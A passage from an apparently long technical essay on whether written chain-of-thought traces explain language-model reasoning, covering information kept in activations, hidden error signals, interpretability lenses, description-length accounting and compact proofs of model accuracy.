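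Skipped steps also hide mistakes. If the question allows negative numbers, there are 30 ways to split 144 into two factors, but one of them makes x and y both zero, where the equation is undefined, so the answer is 29. A model that writes "30 divisors with signs, so 30 pairs" has made no visible arithmetic error, but it has left out the check for zero, and a reader has to redo the problem to find the mistake.

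### Results that stay in the activations

The text determines the activations that a model keeps for earlier positions, because the same network run on the same tokens produces the same activations. The activations are therefore not a second memory beside the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally that the stored activations and the next token are enough to compute exactly the prediction that the network would make by rereading the whole text. Levy and colleagues conclude that only the tokens carry information from one pass to the next.

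This is correct, but the model can still use information that isn't written down. Suppose a question says that Ann is 12 and Ben is three times as old. While the network processes the word "old", a middle layer can compute 36. Even if the trace never gives Ben's age, a later pass can attend to that position and use the number. The text and the network's parameters together determine the 36, so a person who has only the text must do the multiplication too.

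Models do store results this way. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), researchers corrected one fact in a prompt but updated only the activations at that fact's position. The model's decision hardly changed, because the model had already reached a conclusion while reading the prompt and stored it at later positions, including punctuation marks. The fact's own position accounted for less than 1% of the decision.

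Such unwritten results can't replace a long trace, because a chain of them can be no longer than the model's opaque serial depth allows. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for reading traces on this limit. They claim that transformers must use the trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about current models. Neither rules out many short unwritten results alongside the written ones.

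### Whether the written state is enough

Researchers can test whether the state is complete by deleting everything except the question and the current state, recomputing the activations from what remains, and checking whether the model continues as before.

*MEMENTO* (2026) reports something close to this test. Its models reason in blocks, write a summary after each block, and then lose access to the block. Normally they keep the summary's activations, which the network computed while the block was visible. When the researchers kept the same summary text but recomputed its activations without the block, performance fell by 15 percentage points. The original activations therefore held information that was missing from the summary's text.

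*AbridgeKV* (2026) goes further and compresses each block into pause tokens, which have no readable content. The researchers planted four-digit numbers in some blocks and later asked the model for them. The model recalled the numbers as often after eight compressions as after one. It never recalled a number when the researchers removed the pause tokens for the block that contained it. In its ordinary solutions, the model also used these tokens to reuse numbers from earlier blocks.

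Both systems learned to compress their reasoning, so they may depend on unwritten information more than ordinary models do. But *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes a similar effect in all five models it tested. When the software kept only the most recent activations, the models could still use information from text whose activations had been dropped, because later positions had picked it up. However, stored information may go unused. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) shows that a model's activations at the description of an update hold information that the model rarely retrieves, although a small trained add-on can extract it.

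Other experiments suggest that the written text carries the model's state. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) finds that models did as well when their traces kept only the intermediate results. When the researchers replaced one of these results with a random value, the models continued from the new value. *Trace as State* (2026) places the trace from one run, as plain text, before a long document in a new run. The paper reports a benefit, which must come through the words because the old activations are gone.

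The condition therefore seems to hold when the state is one or two values that the task clearly defines. It held by design in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, where a program supplied the state. It fails, at least in part, when the state is everything a model has worked out about an open problem and the text summarizes it.

### Whether the same step works the same way everywhere

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* whether a model represents the same kind of step in the same way across different problems. They collected correct traces from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B on mathematics and theorem-based questions. They then used GPT-5 to divide the traces into steps of eight kinds, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, rearranging an equation and doing arithmetic.

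The team trained a simple classifier to recognise the kind of step from the activations and tested it on steps it had not seen. Its score is the chance that it ranks a step of the right kind above one of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier could use | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words of the step | 0.849 | 0.802 |
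| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

In the middle layers, the same token had different activations depending on the kind of step it appeared in, so the activations carry more information about the kind of step than the words alone. The classifier for Qwen3-8B also worked, without retraining, on graduate-level science questions and a second set of mathematics problems. When the team blocked the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for that kind of step weakened, so the preceding text helps determine what the model does next.

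This is moderate evidence that the kinds of step people see in a trace also exist inside the network. It doesn't show that the model carries out each kind in one way, since different heuristics could produce two sums that both count as arithmetic. The labels came from the text and are approximate. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 steps. Jeong and colleagues did not try to change a model's behaviour through these activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses them to choose its next step.

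A more direct test would put the same state in many settings and compare what the model writes next. For long addition, the same two digits and carry would appear in the second column and the fortieth, and in a shopping bill as well as a bare sum. GPT-4's uneven results on ciphers and Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic addition suggest that a model can fail this test even on simple tasks.

### Longer jumps between written steps

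Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that stronger models leave larger gaps between written steps, so traces will explain less and less. They cite Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on a software-engineering benchmark with 76% fewer tokens.

A shorter trace is weak evidence that a model does more reasoning between written steps, because the model may only have dropped padding. Greenblatt's tests without a trace are better evidence, because a model that can chain several facts in one forward pass has less need to write each one down. Korbak and colleagues accept that fewer tasks will require a trace as models do more complex reasoning in their activations.

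Researchers could measure the jumps by giving successive models the same problems and using a program to split each sentence into elementary operations, as in the problem with 15 pairs. If the number of operations per sentence rises from model to model, the jumps are getting longer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier measure, in which a language model grades traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether they contain the reasoning a person needs to reach the answer. But coverage depends on the reader. A trained mathematician can easily fill in the steps missing from the sentence about 144, but those steps may not be the ones the model used.

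### Mistakes that don't show

In long addition, an error in a step appears as an error in a written sentence. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests whether this holds more widely by comparing two classifiers that predict whether a trace will end in a wrong answer, one from the words of the first step and the other from the model's activations at that step. If the activations predict failure better than the words, they contain information about the failure that a reader of the trace can't see.

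For Qwen2.5-3B, activations at the first step scored 0.787 on the same scale, almost as high as the 0.800 at the end of the trace. The sample was only 89 traces, so the true first-step score could be much lower. An early signal may also reflect how hard the problem is, which would predict failure before any step had gone wrong. The paper's title calls the signal diagnostic, not causal.

Conversely, a written trace can contain an error while the model's activations still hold enough information to solve the problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying activations from single tokens of a written trace into a run in which the model had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately. This often produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, sometimes even when the trace was wrong.

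Jeong and colleagues also tested their classifier on Qwen3-8B traces that ended in a wrong answer. It identified the kind of step almost as well when the step contained a factual error (0.955) as when it didn't (0.971). So the activations can show that a model is doing arithmetic without showing that the arithmetic is wrong.

### Reading the unwritten steps

If researchers could read the results that stay in the activations, they could add them to the trace and shorten the jumps. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that does part of this, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations there affects the last layer, and averaged the effect over later positions and 1,000 texts:

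J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then converts the result into token scores as the last layer normally does, which gives a ranked list of words.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and had it answer immediately. The lens showed 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. The model wrote only 49, so the lens had revealed two unwritten steps in the right order.

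The researchers also changed the representations that the lens read. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. At least in those cases, the lens had found something the model was using.

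In a further experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. Claude's accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because a model that writes down its intermediate results has less need to hold them in its activations.

The lens still misses a lot. The directions it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and it can name only concepts that fit in one token. It also lists words without showing how they relate. On the problem with 15 pairs, it might show 144 before the model writes it, but it couldn't show that the model got there by adding 144 to both sides. Swapping one number word for another worked poorly, which matters because the unwritten results in mathematics are often numbers. The researchers don't know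 whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form the lens reads badly.

The lens doesn't show all of a model's computation. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no number appeared in the lens unless the researchers asked for one. The lens can therefore reveal some steps the model doesn't write down, but an empty readout doesn't show that there were none. Outsiders can try the method on open models, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, gives a small example.

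### Whether this counts as an explanation

Levy and colleagues make the case against with the Catalan numbers, a series in which each term comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs each number to compute the next, but the list does not explain 42. Another program could compute two terms at a time and write only the second, or add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when reading it back. Levy and colleagues use these examples to argue that a state only has to support the next computation. They argue that it need not describe the previous computation, and that the model may interpret it differently than a reader would.

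The objection is right about the list, but a two-level explanation consists of the list and a rule, and experiments can find the rule without opening the program. The Catalan numbers also follow a shorter rule that uses only the previous term:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ × (4n − 2) / (n + 1)

Both rules produce the same list. If we change the 2 in the list to a 3 and ask for the term after 5, the first rule gives 16, while the second still gives 14. Editing a model's trace can distinguish between procedures in the same way, although a model that notices the edit may switch to another method, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to have done with altered sums.

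The objection about private meanings is harder to dismiss, because reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't reward readable text. Levy and colleagues suggest that models' reasoning may stay readable anyway because models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a private code would go against what they learned. They also see a tension that more training may not remove. The same tokens would have to carry the computation and describe it, and the best text for one purpose may be poor for the other.

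*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) makes a broader objection, that the reasoning takes place in the activations and the trace is at most a partial view of it. It cites models whose activations show whether an answer will be right before the text reaches it. This is a strong argument against treating the trace alone as the explanation, but a weaker one against an account that includes a black box at every step, provided that little computation happens inside each box.

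Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding the intermediate states of a computation, from algorithmic transparency, which means being able to use those states to reconstruct how the model got its output. A trace of long addition gives both. The sentence about 144 gives only variable transparency, because its numbers all make sense but don't let us reconstruct how the model got its output. Whether it is reasonable to call the account an explanation therefore depends on both the task and the model.

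A prediction test could show which tasks qualify. Researchers would take an open-weight model, read some of its traces, and write down a procedure and a description of the step function. Without changing either, they would then predict the next state on new problems, including longer ones, problems in unfamiliar wording, and traces with an altered state. The predictions would have to cover the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the best possible score is about how often two runs of the model from the same point agree. If two runs agree 95% of the time and the account predicts 93% of the states, little is left to explain. If it predicts 60%, researchers can try to make it accurate by adding exceptions for particular contexts and skipped steps, but an account with enough exceptions would be so long that it explained no more than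 the network itself.

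## How short a two-level explanation can be

Researchers measure the length of an explanation in bits and call it description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard formula, which goes back to Rissanen in 1978:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

For a reasoning model, M is the explanation and D is a set of the model's traces. L(M) is the number of bits needed to write the explanation, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions until they match the traces exactly. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Listing every trace removes the need for corrections, but the list is as long as the data.

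Correcting a prediction takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the explanation assigned to what the model wrote. Suppose an explanation of long addition assigns 99% probability to its predicted next digit and splits the other 1% among the nine remaining digits. A digit that matches the prediction takes about 0.01 bits to encode, and a slip takes almost 10. If the model slips 1% of the time, the average is 0.11 bits per digit, compared with 3.3 bits for a reader with no explanation. An explanation 1,400 bits long would therefore save more bits than it uses after about 440 digits.

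If an explanation is treated as a program that generates the data, the length of the shortest one is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no method can compute (*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, 2024). The length of any explanation we find is therefore only an upper limit on the shortest length, and failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

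### Counting the bits of long addition

Long addition is the best case for a two-level explanation. The loop over the columns takes about 60 characters of code, or roughly 500 bits if the reader already knows the programming language. Each of the 200 digit facts has one of 20 possible results, from 0 to 19, so it takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The whole table takes 864 bits, even if some of the model's entries are wrong. The total is about 1,400 bits for numbers of any length.

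An explanation of a model that adds in a single pass has to cover whole numbers instead of digits. The table compares the two using bit counts that were calculated for illustration and do not come from any study.

| Account | What it covers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps: the loop and 200 digit facts | Numbers of any length | about 1,400 |
| Single pass: "adds correctly", plus a list of the sums it gets wrong | Numbers up to 300 | about 17,600 |
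| The same, at the same accuracy | Numbers up to 3,000 | about 1,750,000 |
| Single pass: which neurons do the adding | One operation, results up to 1,000 | about 24,000 |

The two middle figures assume that the model gets 97% of sums right, as Llama3-8B did, and that its mistakes follow no pattern. The list of mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so a range ten times as wide needs a hundred times as many bits. The last figure uses Nikankin and colleagues' count of 3,200 important neurons per operation, about 1.5% of the neurons in the layers they studied. It covers only identifying those neurons, and describing the heuristics would take more bits.

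How fast such an explanation grows with the range of numbers depends on the mechanism. A heuristic for sums between 150 and 180 covers only that band, so ten times the range needs ten times as many heuristics. A heuristic for the last digit works for numbers of any size. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right that models add on dials, each extra digit might need only one more dial, and the explanation of a single pass could also be short, though only for numbers that fit in one token.

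### What the addition count leaves out

The 1,400-bit description covers only a model that is already doing long addition. It leaves out how the model recognises that a shopping bill calls for addition, why it picks this method, and what it does when a step fails.

Some of these gaps can be filled with a short addition. If a model switches methods at certain lengths, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may do, recording whether it switches at each length up to 100 digits adds at most 100 bits. The effects of wording take longer to describe, because there is no short list of the ways to ask for a sum. An explanation that predicts GPT-4's answers on ciphers has to be longer still, because it must include how common each word is. Much of what a language model learns is knowledge of that kind.

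Wording can also change what researchers see inside the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the 20 most active features in interpretable stand-in networks trained to reproduce a model's activations. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, about 13 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20 when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 7 stayed after a full paraphrase, averaged over layers. The stand-ins may account for part of this change. The model's computation may also have changed, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-word swaps. In either case, a list of features that explains one prompt may not explain a paraphrase of it.

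The model also has to decide whether to check a step or go back, which reinforcement learning seems to teach as a set of heuristics. Describing these decisions takes bits even if every step is simple. If a model picks each step from 1,000 possible ones and the explanation can't predict the choice, specifying each choice takes about 10 bits. A trace of 200 steps then takes 2,000 bits, more than the whole explanation of long addition.

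### One answer, one kind of task, the whole model

How much a trace shortens an explanation depends on what is being explained. To explain one answer, such as 478 + 356 = 834, a reader needs the trace, the rule for adding columns and three digit facts. The explanation can take as given that the model has recognised the problem and chosen a method. To explain how a model adds in general, a reader needs the full table of digit sums, the ways the model recognises a sum and the way it handles mistakes. Explaining the whole model requires this for every kind of task, plus how the model chooses among them. The function that produces the next step from any possible text is the network itself, so when explaining the whole model, the trace shortens only the account of how steps combine.

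The same pattern appears within a single forward pass. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model with 67 million parameters into simple components. About 10,000 of these are in use, but on average only 205 matter for any one token. Each component consists of two lists that together hold 1,536 to 3,840 numbers. The components for one token therefore contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the 28 million weights outside the model's token tables. All 10,000 together contain 15 to 38 million, about as many as the weights they replace.

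The short explanation is also less accurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that their method marked as necessary for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8–12% of its training. When they kept all the components, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training.

Explaining each answer doesn't necessarily explain the task. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of inventing a separate component for each input, chosen to produce the right output. Together, these components reproduce every answer but are only a lookup table. To rule this out, they require that the model still work when they remove any combination of unneeded components. Their own components only partly pass this test. The output stayed fairly close to the original when an automatic search for harmful removals ran for 20 steps,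 but not when it ran for 160. Reading a separate procedure into each reasoning trace could likewise produce only a lookup table.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures both the length and the accuracy of an explanation by turning it into a proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and the accuracy it guarantees shows how much the explanation captures.

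The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. The table shows four of the team's 102 proof strategies.

| How the proof treats the model | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
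|---|---|---|
| Runs it on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Splits it into its separate paths and tests only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the attention rule to avoid testing every set of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Replaces one path with a simple approximation and limits the leftover error crudely | 2²¹ | close to 0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs after that save few additional operations and lower the guarantee much more. The models are equally accurate in every case, but the guarantee falls because the proof assumes the worst possible value for whatever it doesn't explain.

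Understanding helps more as inputs get longer. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is infeasible. The second strategy guaranteed an average of 88.4% in less than two minutes.

The main obstacle was error with no visible structure. The attention rule comes from multiplying four matrices, each close to a simple pattern with a small leftover. Nobody knows a short reason why the leftovers don't reinforce one another, so the proof must assume that they do. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such noise stays small. They suggest arguing about typical errors instead of the worst ones, though this would no longer give a strict guarantee.

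Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) limits the error of an explanation one layer at a time:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ is the new error that layer adds. If every layer doubles the error and adds 0.01, εₗ is 0.15 after four layers and about 41 after twelve. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a useful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole network.

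### From one step to many

Writing a token stops this multiplication, because it rounds small errors away. If every step is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever came before, then

P(all n steps right) ≥ 1 − nε

The errors add up instead of multiplying. Unlike the pⁿ used for the Tower of Hanoi, the formula holds even if errors come in clusters, but it guarantees nothing once n reaches 1/ε.

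The small transformers show how quickly this happens. If one of them searched a list of 301 numbers for the largest, reading the largest so far and three new numbers at each step, it would take 100 steps. Gross and colleagues did not run such a chain, and these figures are calculated from their guarantees.

| Guarantee for one step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Worthless from |
|---|---|---|---|
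| 99.92% | 99% | 92% | 1,250 steps |
| 95.3% | 53% | nothing | 22 steps |
| 70.2% | nothing | nothing | 4 steps |

To guarantee 90% over a trace of 10,000 steps, a proof would have to show that each step is right 99.999% of the time.

Even the table overstates what the proofs guarantee for a chain. The proofs cover inputs picked at random, but after a few steps the largest number so far is usually close to 63, so later inputs are no longer random. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on almost 790,000 inputs, and a chain could in principle reach those inputs repeatedly. A safe guarantee has to hold for every state the trace can reach. Researchers could test all 200 digit facts of long addition directly, but each fact can appear within an enormous number of different texts, and the model attends to the surrounding text too. Testing 200 bare prompts would be enough only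 if a program gave the model nothing else, much as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run.

Such guarantees are far off for real language models. Ladner and Althoff checked their stand-in networks one layer at a time because current methods can't follow the possible activations through a full model. The difference they had to allow for also grew in later layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding from one input also holds for similar inputs, but its guarantees get looser as the network's vectors get longer.

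### A library of steps or a copy of the model

An optimist can argue that most of a model's complexity lies in a library of reusable steps, such as digit sums or substitution into an equation, so that describing the library once would allow short descriptions of thousands of procedures. Learning theory supports part of this. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, proved that when one fixed step function produces every step, the number of examples needed to learn it need not grow with the length of the trace. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar result for a learner that sees the written steps and receives its examples one at a time.

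There is also some evidence that networks reuse internal components. Llama3.1-8B uses the same mechanism to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, so a little over half also served at least one other operation.

A pessimist can accept the theorems and still object that the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the step function is. If it is as complicated as the network, that number is enormous even if it doesn't grow with length. The theorems also concern learners that see complete traces, while reinforcement learning mostly rewards final answers. Bushnaq and colleagues' components take up about as much space as the weights, as a pessimist would expect. But the model was small and did not reason at length, and a few words might describe many of the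 components.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gives the pessimist another example. Somani studied how a network the size of GPT-2 produces the right closing mark for a quote or bracket. For brackets, the part extracted from the network was exact only if it included all 144 attention heads. For quotes, a circuit with only three connections passed the checks, but Somani had constructed it to have a short explanation.

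Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but not brevity, so it puts little pressure on a network to be easy to describe. According to *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (2023), Lan and colleagues trained recurrent networks for short descriptions as well as accuracy, and this yielded provably correct solutions to tasks that standard methods only approximate. So training for brevity can produce explicit procedures, at least in small networks.

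Nobody has yet measured how fast the library of steps grows as the account covers more kinds of task. Researchers could write two-level accounts of one open-weight reasoning model for 10, 20, 40 and 80 kinds of task, require the same accuracy on new traces, and count the bits that each group of tasks adds. If ten kinds need 1,000 steps and eighty need 1,500, the model is reusing a library. If eighty need 8,000, it has a separate set of steps for each kind of task, and the account is approaching a copy of the model. Researchers would have to count the bits for choosing a step separately, since a small library with unpredictable choices could still need a long account. They would also have to agree on what to count. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short description of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure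 of how simple a component's computation is.
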